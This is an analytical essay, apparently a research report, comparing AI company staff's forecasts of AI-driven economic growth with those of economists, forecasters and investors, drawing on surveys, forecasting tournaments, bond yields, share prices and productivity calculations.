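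Anthropic's staff and the public agree about what AI can already do, which is some evidence against the experience explanation. If staff had mainly learned from experience how capable AI is, they should rate today's models more highly than the public does.

They may instead have learned how quickly AI improves and how much time it saves once a company has reorganised around it. The appendix to the survey by Sacher and colleagues offers some support for this. In Anthropic's economic model, the typical adult's answers imply 5.4% growth in 2030, while the typical staff member's imply 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contribute most to that difference, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The staff's beliefs come largely from work at one unusual company, but the model applies them to the whole economy.

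### Does using AI change people's forecasts?

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were also the most worried about their jobs. Anthropic used Claude to classify open-ended answers from 80,508 people. Among those whom AI had not slowed down, the share who thought AI threatened their job rose steadily with the speed-up they described.

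This is what the experience explanation predicts, but it doesn't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. A translator whose work AI does well will save a lot of time and have good reason to fear for her job, even if she expected both before she tried it. People whom AI had slowed down were also unusually worried. Some were artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work but feared it would flood their market. The respondents all had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part, and their worries about their own jobs are not forecasts for the economy.

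Following the same people over time would be a better test. Anthropic tracked its engineers' output this way but not their expectations, and the September repeat of its public survey went to different people. LEAP surveys the same experts every month, so it could compare members who start using agents with members who don't. But the members who start might already have been changing their minds, so randomly assigning access to agents would be better still.

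Discussion alone seems to change few minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months debating the risk to humanity from AI and other dangers, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their views hardly converged. Although growth is a less emotive subject than extinction, this result is a reason to doubt that a better briefing would close the gap between AI company staff and economists.

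### Who goes to work at an AI company

Some people at AI companies expected AI to be transformative before they worked there. From 2019, for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy on a set of hypotheses that a colleague summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", as he recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, so his expectations can't have come from working there.

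Not everyone joins for such reasons. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's staff as a mix of true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI) and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing. If selection explains the high forecasts, the believers should expect much more from AI than colleagues who came for the money, but if experience explains them, the two groups' forecasts should become more alike the longer they work there.

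Anthropic's growth makes another test possible. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two-thirds of them are new, so Anthropic could compare the forecasts of people who joined last month with those of people who joined in 2022. A higher forecast from the 2022 group would be ambiguous, though, because they have more experience but were probably also more convinced at the start. Joining an AI company before ChatGPT came out took more faith in the technology than joining a famous one in 2026.

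Selection also affects who answers a survey. Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees by October, so the 1,334 who answered in August were probably at least about two-fifths of the staff. Of those who answered, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Even if only half of the other employees expected this, the figure for the whole company would be about 66%, well above the public's 39%.

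Selection of this kind could matter more in the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which only 30 AI company staff took part. One of the survey's superforecasters suspects that they may have been the people who had seen the least impact from AI and so had time to spare. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he writes that he would have expected AI experts to forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050 as they did. If he is right, selection has made insiders look more like economists than they are. His explanation is a guess, but with a response rate of just over 1%, the sample could easily be unrepresentative in this way.

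Some people join AI companies because they already expect rapid progress, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence than it looks. If a thousand employees joined because they found the same argument convincing, their views aren't independent judgements of it. This selection doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Someone who joined in 2019 because she expected rapid progress turned out to understand the technology better than most people who stayed away.

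### Shares, jobs and reputations

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, which are worth more if investors believe AI will transform the economy. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic published both the expectations survey and the employment report in mid-October, shortly before going public.

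Self-interest doesn't easily explain some of the answers. Most staff expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, and exaggerating that figure would be an odd way to win over customers and politicians. Anthropic's economists have also published results that make AI look less dramatic. In March they found "limited evidence" that AI had affected unemployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in July Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far.

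A critic could also explain these results by self-interest. Predictions of huge change attract investors, and reports that nobody has lost a job yet reassure regulators. An explanation that fits every possible result can't be tested, so it is better to look at people whose interests have changed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances even faster than many people at the companies expect. One case can't settle the matter, but it shows that someone can still hold extreme expectations after losing a financial motive for them.

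People outside the industry have interests too, but a survey of Claude users suggests that they aren't protecting themselves by denying that AI could do their work. If they were, those in the most exposed jobs should be the most dismissive. Instead, the share who saw a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in exposure, measured as the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. However, workers in denial may avoid Claude altogether, in which case the survey would have missed them.

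An economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, as her colleagues do, risks little damage to her reputation if they all turn out to be wrong. If she forecasts 15% and growth is 2.5%, she may be criticized for it for the rest of her career. At an AI company, a cautious forecast may be more embarrassing than a bold one.

### Which trend to extend

Engineers and economists both extend past trends, but they choose different ones. McCrory said at Harvard in September that the span of tasks models can complete by themselves doubles about every four to seven months, according to 赵's Chinese account of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. If that refers to the length of a task, a model that can do a day's work today could in four years do a task of about 23 working weeks at the slower rate, or nearly 16 working years at the faster rate.

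An economist might start instead from American income per person, which has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers have all arrived since then without changing that average much. Someone who starts from this trend will find 15% growth hard to believe, even if they use the same AI as someone who starts from the first trend and finds 2% hard to believe.

McCrory works at Anthropic and so shares much of his colleagues' access and many of their incentives, but he is an economist. He estimates that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Together with the 1.7% long-run growth that the Congressional Budget Office expects, that would make about 3.5%, a fifth of the rate that the typical staff member's answers imply for 2030.

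Much of this difference arises because McCrory and the staff were answering different questions, rather than because of their training. McCrory's estimate assumes AI stays at its current level, whereas the staff were imagining the AI of 2030. He also describes a "J-curve", in which companies spend heavily on reorganising before they see any gain. A fair test would ask him and the engineers for the same forecast, without specifying how capable AI will be.

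In LEAP, which provides a cleaner comparison, computer scientists considered rapid AI progress less likely than economists did, but expected the economy to grow faster if it happened. The two professions seem to think about economies differently. Better knowledge of new models doesn't explain both results very well, and neither does the possibility that people with faith in AI are more likely to become computer scientists.

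Investors may judge AI by the booms they remember. Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel found in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009) that younger fund managers bought more technology shares than older ones during the boom of the late 1990s, and chased rising prices more. If memories of past crashes now make people in finance sceptical, those who worked through the crash of 2000 should doubt AI shares more than colleagues who began in 2015. But as with the railways, a crash in AI shares would not mean that the technology had failed.

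People with similar training can make very different forecasts. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, written by a superforecaster, gives rapid progress a probability of 49% and forecasts growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The typical superforecaster expected 2.5% for the late 2040s. The writer thinks the others relied too heavily on past growth and did not consider that human-level AI would be like a rapid increase in population, adding far more workers.

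### Who was right about AI's abilities

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and could not adjust them afterwards. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared those forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to results at least as good as those AI achieved by mid-2025.

| AI milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
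|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but still gave each a probability below 50%. The superforecasters' excellent record on geopolitics was a poor guide to how well they would forecast AI.

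A reader who trusted both groups equally before the Olympiad result should afterwards favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 79% to 21%. Multiplying the ratios for all four milestones would favour the experts far more, but it would be a mistake because the milestones aren't independent. A single misjudgement about how fast language models would improve could explain the gap between the groups on all four.

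But across all the questions decided by then, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in making hydrogen with clean energy and in capturing carbon from the air. So the superforecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology, and specialists can overestimate progress in their own field.

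LEAP should eventually give a better record, because it asks many more questions and asks them regularly. The answers to its questions about economic growth up to 2030 and 2050 won't be known for years, so it can't yet show which group understands AI's effect on the economy.

### Who was right about its effects

No comparable tournament has scored forecasts of AI's economic effects, and most of the record consists of individual predictions. People remember the spectacular failures, so a list of them can show how insiders go wrong but not how often.

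Insiders have sometimes overestimated what AI would be able to do. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. He was also trying to persuade investors at the time, so either financial interest or overconfidence could explain his prediction.

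In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but America now has more radiologists than it did then. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton knew far more about image recognition than almost any economist, but that knowledge was little help in understanding the rest of a radiologist's job.

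Dario Amodei similarly predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, after his deadline, Google's chief executive put the share at his company at nearly half. At Amodei's company, Anthropic, the share has since passed 80%. He was roughly right about where Anthropic was heading, but expected the change too early at other companies.

Anthropic's leaders still draw conclusions about the economy from what happens inside the company. Jack Clark, a co-founder, says it now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", and he expects the same change to hit the wider economy hard, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. The company's hiring partly supports this. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, and about a third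 of its machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the case of radiologists shows that some occupations may not follow at all, even if Anthropic is on average a year and a half ahead, as McCrory estimates.

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, but his forecast hasn't failed, because its period runs to 2030 and a statement about what "could" happen can never strictly fail. People could score a specific probability, such as a 40% chance that unemployment will exceed 10% by May 2030.

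Economists have also made wrong forecasts about technology. Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel prize, wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Before METR's programming experiment, economists expected AI to cut the programmers' working time by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. Both groups were far too optimistic about a question that lay between their fields.

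### Does being right about capability earn trust about growth?

The tournament is a good reason to give extra weight to insiders' forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but how much that should change a growth forecast depends on what happens once AI can do it. A reader who trusted insiders completely on capability might give rapid progress a 70% chance, moderate progress 25% and slow progress 5%. Using the growth rates that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect in each case, she would forecast growth of about 3.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 2.6% using the economists' own probabilities. To reach 10% or more, she would also have to trust insiders about adoption, investment and the parts of the economy that AI doesn't speed up, and their record on all three is much weaker.

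*FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* offers the best objection to separating capability from adoption. Economists expect AI to spread slowly because existing companies are slow to change, but sufficiently capable AI could start new companies and do most of the work in them. Those companies would have no old software to replace and few staff to retrain, so someone who was right about capability would indirectly be right about adoption too.

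This argument is stronger for software than for hospitals, which would still need buildings, licences and patients willing to go there. It is also easier to test than a growth forecast for 2050. If it is right, new companies with very few employees should start taking many customers from established ones well before the effect appears in national output. The superforecaster expects that effect to become obvious around early 2030.

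## What market prices say about investors' beliefs

Investors back their beliefs with money, so prices may reveal expectations that surveys of people in finance never asked about. In early December 2026, bond prices didn't suggest that most investors expected explosive growth within ten years, although they were consistent with a modest chance of it. AI shares were expensive, but high share prices don't require fast economic growth, because an AI company can earn huge profits in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

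### Why expecting to be rich should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and may want to borrow, while those who don't expect to survive have no reason to save. Either way, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, which pushes rates up.

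Economists call the formula behind this the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth in consumption)

- The real interest rate is what a safe loan pays each year above inflation. In the United States, the usual measure is the yield on government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.
- Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending the same amount next year. It includes the chance that they will be dead by then.
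- Aversion to uneven consumption is how much people dislike being poor in some years and rich in others. A value of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.
- Growth in consumption is the yearly rise in what the average person consumes, after inflation.

With logarithmic utility and impatience of 1% a year, the real interest rate is about 3% if investors are certain of 2% annual growth, and about 31% if they are certain of 30%. The 30-year American real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a blog post, concluding that either investors were right to think transformative AI unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

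Past data support the rule, but only loosely. Chow and colleagues compared long-run growth forecasts with real rates in dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their long-run growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained only 1–10% of the variation in rate changes.

### Why a modest probability is hard to see

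Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance that consumption will grow by 2% next year and a 10% chance that it will grow by 17%, roughly the growth rate that the answers of Anthropic's staff imply for 2030. Average growth is then 3.5%, so the rule suggests a rate of 4.5%. The exact answer is slightly lower, because what matters is how much people will value an extra dollar in each case:

0.9 ÷ 1.02 + 0.1 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.968

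Dividing this by 1.01 to account for impatience gives 0.958, today's price for a safe dollar paid next year. The interest rate is therefore 1 ÷ 0.958 − 1, or about 4.4%.

Long-term bonds respond even less. This table extends the example to a 10% chance that growth will be 17% in every year of the loan:

| Length of loan | Real rate with certain growth of 2% | Real rate with a 10% chance of 17% growth |
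|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.4% |

After ten years of 17% growth, people would be nearly five times as rich, so a bond's payment would be worth little to them. The bond's price today depends mostly on the 90% chance that this growth doesn't happen and they still need the money. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the ten-year rate slightly more, to about 4.1%.

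Fear of losing money can hide even these effects. If investors saw a 10% chance of 17% growth, a 10% chance that their consumption would fall by 15%, and an 80% chance of the usual 2%, the one-year rate would be about 2.3%. That is lower than the rate would be if they expected AI to change nothing, because people save more when they might become poorer. So investors who are convinced that AI will cause upheaval, but unsure whether they will gain from it, could help keep rates low.

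The beliefs of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues would be even harder to detect in market prices. If investors shared them and became ten percentage points more confident of rapid AI progress, real rates would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Bond yields can move about that much in a day. On 15 October, for instance, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*).

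### Why real yields have risen

Real yields are much higher than when Chow and colleagues first made their argument. The ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reports that it was 2.95% a few days later. Anyone who bet in January 2023 that real rates would rise has been right so far, though expectations of transformative AI may not be why they rose.

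The formula gives a rough limit on how much of the rise in yields since 2022 could come from belief in explosive growth. If AI explained the entire rise, and investors expected either 2% or 17% growth for the next ten years, they would be assigning the faster rate a probability of about one in six. If AI explained a fifth of the rise, the probability would be about 3.5%. Both figures assume that investors have logarithmic utility and that AI had no effect on yields in 2022.

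Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth. They consider inflation and government deficits more important (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). A more hopeful strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that bond investors may be anticipating a productivity boom (Reuters, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 2026).

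Inflation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rise in yields. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in the ten-year yield between February and September was in the real yield, which excludes expected inflation. Government borrowing is a more likely cause. In October, about 80% of a Clark Center panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in yields across advanced economies (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026).

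AI could also raise interest rates without anyone expecting to be much richer. Robertson (2026) reports in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real yields across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. If a company borrows $50 billion to build data centres, it competes with other borrowers for savings, and its lenders need only believe that it will repay them.

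In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) argues that American data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit, rather than AI, as the cause of higher bond yields. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) adds evidence from November, when AI shares fell sharply on worries about permits and rules for data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen too, but they hardly moved.

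The October fall in yields that Yardeni describes suggests the opposite, because it came during a similar scare about AI and despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. But frightened investors often move money from shares to bonds, which lowers yields even if nobody changes their forecast for 2035. A few days of trading in October or November therefore can't settle the question.

### What yields did when new AI models came out

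*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors treated new models as evidence of faster growth.

Instead, bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model's release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

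Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they calculated that chance would produce results this strong about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and about 13% of the time in a window of 30 days, which is too often to rule out chance.

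They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved closer, and changed little around the 13 where it moved further away. This makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI, but the sample is small, and leaving out certain sets of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant. Two of the models also came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which may have affected yields too.

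In the simplest economic model, each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Across 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points. If investors had started at 2%, they would now expect growth of only 0.5%, which is hard to believe. Investors might instead have come to think either extinction or unlimited abundance less likely, but that would also require very large changes in belief. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider several other explanations:

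| Explanation | Why good news about AI would lower yields | Could investors expect faster growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth or fewer extremes | People expect to consume less later, or think extinction or abundance less likely | No, in the simplest model |
| Gains go to shareholders | People who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer | Yes |
| The rich save more | Owners of AI shares put much of their new wealth into other assets, including bonds | Yes |
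| Safer government debt | Growth brings in more tax, so lenders worry less about government finances | Yes |

The last explanation comes from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If investors had come to see American debt as safer, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price around the releases, which counts against the explanation.

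Bond yields seem to depend partly on who is likely to benefit from an AI model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Open models probably spread the gains more widely, so this fits the idea that yields fall when investors expect a few shareholders to keep most of the benefit. The result is only suggestive, because open models differ from closed ones in other ways, such as how close they come to the frontier.

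Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_, studied the neutral real rate, the short-term rate they would expect once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they found that its changes in the three-day windows around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. They followed Andrews and Farboodi in choosing AI events, so their test is not fully independent of theirs. Their data also end in 2025, before most of this year's rise.

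Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI should raise or lower the neutral rate. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Governor Michael Barr, who modestly raised his long-run estimate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, argues that AI holds down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower for some time.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will affect the whole economy. That is reasonable if the falls in bond yields are real, but they don't show whether investors expect fast growth, lost wages or something else.

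### Could yields stay low if transformative AI were coming?

Chow and colleagues considered the objection that only a few people might get rich. They replied that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and would save less if they expected to become far richer. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. This second reply is strong for 30% growth but weaker for 5% growth, which could plausibly leave many households worse off.

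The effect of inequality on interest rates depends on how people expect to get a share of the gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca assumes that people who are wealthier when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. In his model, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. But in a 2026 model that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, Maresca shows that AI could raise growth and lower safe interest rates, because the people who hold safe bonds miss out on the gains.

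Another objection is that growth doesn't always make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI made the same food and clothes much cheaper, people would soon have plenty, so another dollar would mean little to them. If it led to a $500,000 treatment that added twenty healthy years to a person's life, many people would save as much as they could. Growth could be very fast in both cases, but interest rates might rise only in the first.

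Investors who expect transformative AI may also be unable to bet on it. Suppose a fund manager expects it in 2045 and bets against 30-year bonds that make a single payment at maturity. If the bonds' real yield first falls from 3% to 2.5%, their price rises by about 16%. She loses money, and her clients may leave long before she is proved right. If she expects extinction, she won't expect to live to collect her winnings, though she can still borrow money and spend it now.

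Investors' reluctance to hold long bets could explain why they ignore AI expected in 2045 better than it could explain why they ignore AI expected in 2030. An investor who bets on transformative AI doesn't need to wait for it to arrive, because she profits as soon as enough other investors come to expect it. If many investors were confident that growth would be explosive within five years, some of them should be willing to hold the bet that long.

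Prices could also be wrong because few investors have thought about the question. In the comments on *AGI and the EMH*, a version of the original blog post, readers argued about whether traders had analysed transformative AI. One suggested that if traders hadn't, that might be evidence that nobody could profit from the analysis. Inattention may have explained prices in 2023, but it is a weaker explanation now that banks such as ING publish estimates of AI's effect on yields. But those estimates cover ordinary productivity gains, and investors could have studied those carefully without considering growth of 17%.

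### What AI share prices imply

AI companies have driven much of the recent rise in American share prices. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, calculated that 32 AI-related companies had added 12.0 percentage points to the S&P 500's return in 2026 by mid-June, while the rest of the index had subtracted 2.3 points. Despite the scares in October and November, the index was near 7,300 in early December, about 90% higher than at the end of 2022.

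These prices show that investors expect AI companies to earn a lot, but even an extremely valuable company can be small compared with the world economy. In September, Greenleaf Trust's *Economic Commentary* (2026) mentioned that Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion when it listed its shares. If investors eventually paid 25 times earnings, the company would need to earn $80 billion a year to be worth that much. That is less than 0.1% of world output, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* put at roughly $100 trillion in 2023.

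Those profits could also come from other companies. Suppose brokers, data providers and software firms earn $60 billion a year from work that AI companies then take over at the same profit. At 25 times earnings, $1.5 trillion in market value would move from those firms' shares to AI shares, while national output might hardly change. Investors seemed to expect something like this in early 2026, when shares in financial services, commercial property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell sharply on fears of AI, according to Robeco's *Divergent*.

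BlackRock's figures suggest that such transfers explain only part of the rise, because the losses on the rest of the index were about a fifth as large as the gains on AI companies. The remaining gains would mean faster growth only if they reflect higher output. They could also reflect profits taken from private or foreign companies, a smaller share of income for workers, or too much optimism.

Faster growth doesn't even have to raise share prices. Suppose a company pays a dividend of $3 a share, growing by 2% a year, and investors require a return of 7%. The share is worth 3 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02), or $60. This table shows what happens if growth rises permanently to 3%, depending on how much people dislike uneven consumption:

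| Aversion to uneven consumption | New required return | New share price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | $67 |
| 1 | 8% | $60 |
| 2 | 9% | $50 |

The company earns more in every row, but investors also demand a higher return, and in the last row the higher return outweighs the extra earnings. Chow and colleagues give other reasons not to use share prices to forecast transformative AI. Companies that aren't publicly traded might build it, governments might take the profits, and shares would be worthless if it killed everyone.

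Some investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. A lawyer who fears losing her job to AI could buy them because they would probably do well if that happened. She might pay more than she thinks the expected profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2026 paper by Andrew Chen that explores this motive.

Share prices barely responded to the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, moved very differently around the releases than around random dates. Investors may have expected most of the new models, or thought that better AI would help some of Nvidia's customers and hurt others.

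AI companies' spending may reveal more than their share prices. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 paper in which Wachter and Wachter combine the largest technology companies' investment plans with industry forecasts and calculate that these imply high but very uncertain economic growth. This is mainly evidence of what technology executives believe, and it fits the high forecasts of AI company staff better than it fits bond yields.

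### Are investors more sceptical than surveys suggest?

Bond investors seem to expect about as much growth from AI as economists do, and far less than Anthropic's staff do. The ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point between early 2026 and its peak around the start of October. If AI caused a fifth of that rise, it added about 0.2 points. Based on the average response that Chow and colleagues found in past data, those 0.2 points correspond to about 0.4 points of extra growth a year. This is close to the half a point that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seem to attribute to AI. Each step is uncertain, so the match is partly luck, but yields would have had to rise much more to imply five or ten points of extra growth.

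If investors were sure of the 17% growth that the staff's answers imply, real interest rates should be far above 3%. Even if each extra percentage point of growth raised real rates by only half a point, 15 extra points of growth would raise them by more than seven points.

Economists and people in finance make similarly cautious predictions about interest rates. Robeco cites a February poll by the Clark Center in which nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral rate. Professional forecasters raised their forecast for the Fed's real policy rate from about 0.7% to 1% between January and August, but still expected rates to fall back later, according to Haver Analytics.

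Some bond investors expect AI to be important but still expect yields to fall. PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, thinks AI may lower neutral rates over the next several years, even as it raises long-run growth, because people will save more as a precaution and expect healthier government finances (PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*). If many bond investors think like this, low yields understate how much growth they expect.

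Share prices seem to reflect less scepticism than some fund managers express when they tell pollsters that AI shares are in a bubble. Many of these managers may own the shares anyway, because they could lose clients if they sold too early.

Bond and share prices don't directly measure what people in finance believe. Central banks and pension funds hold large amounts of government debt for reasons that have little to do with growth, and engineers at AI companies own shares too. Prices are therefore evidence that investors as a whole don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but weaker evidence that bankers or fund managers doubt it more than anyone else.

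## How different beliefs become different growth forecasts

Forecasters who agree about how automation raises output can still predict anything from almost no extra growth to more than 15% a year, because they multiply several uncertain estimates. The simplest calculation multiplies the share of work AI can do by how widely people use it and by how much it saves on each task. Someone who is moderately more optimistic about each ends up with a far higher forecast.

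### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. For example, if haircuts made up 1% of all spending and a new tool cut their cost by 20%, productivity would rise by 0.2%.

These are the inputs behind the figure of 0.71% in his 2024 draft:

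| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Share of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on that work | 27% |
| Labour's share of the total cost | 57% |

Multiplying the top two figures gives 4.6% of the economy, and multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of 15.4%. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71%, over ten years, which is about 0.07% a year.

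Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The 27% comes from experiments with tasks such as writing and customer service, which AI can learn fairly easily. Other work depends more on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for this, he lowered his estimate to below 0.55%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers not to mistake the ten-year total for a yearly rate. The post describes a yearly rise of 0.71 percentage points, about ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure, as plausible.

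The next table replaces his inputs with values that a technology worker might choose. The 75% share of work is the average that Anthropic's staff expect for their own working hours by 2030. The 75% saving matches most of these workers' reports that a task takes them a quarter of the time. The 60% comes from the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Anthropic's economic model.

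| Inputs | Total productivity gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| AI could affect 75% of work | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 60% of affected work is worth automating | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| AI saves 75% of labour costs | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| All three changes | 19% | 1.8% |
| All three changes, in five years instead of ten | 19% | 3.6% |

Each change alone raises the result less than fourfold, but together they raise it about 27-fold. An economist and an engineer could therefore agree on how much time AI saves and still have very different forecasts.

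The engineer's inputs also need some correction, because Anthropic's staff were describing their own jobs. Korinek and colleagues count only 62% of American workers as having knowledge jobs, such as management, sales and office work. If AI could affect 75% of those jobs and none of the others, the 19% gain would fall to 12%.

Economists who use similar methods with different inputs get higher figures. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* puts the addition to labour productivity growth at 1.8 points a year, the figure McCrory cites.

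Anthropic obtained that figure by having Claude estimate how much time it had saved people in real conversations. The estimated savings ranged from 56% for hardware problems to 90% for healthcare assistance. The estimates left out time people spent on the task after the conversation, such as checking the answer. On average, they imply that people work about five times as fast with AI. Korinek and colleagues instead start from field trials and leading firms, and assume that people currently work 1.35 to 1.57 times as fast with AI.

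### The work that people still have to do

Acemoglu's multiplication is accurate when AI affects a small part of the economy, but when AI affects a large part, the forecast depends much more on the remaining work.

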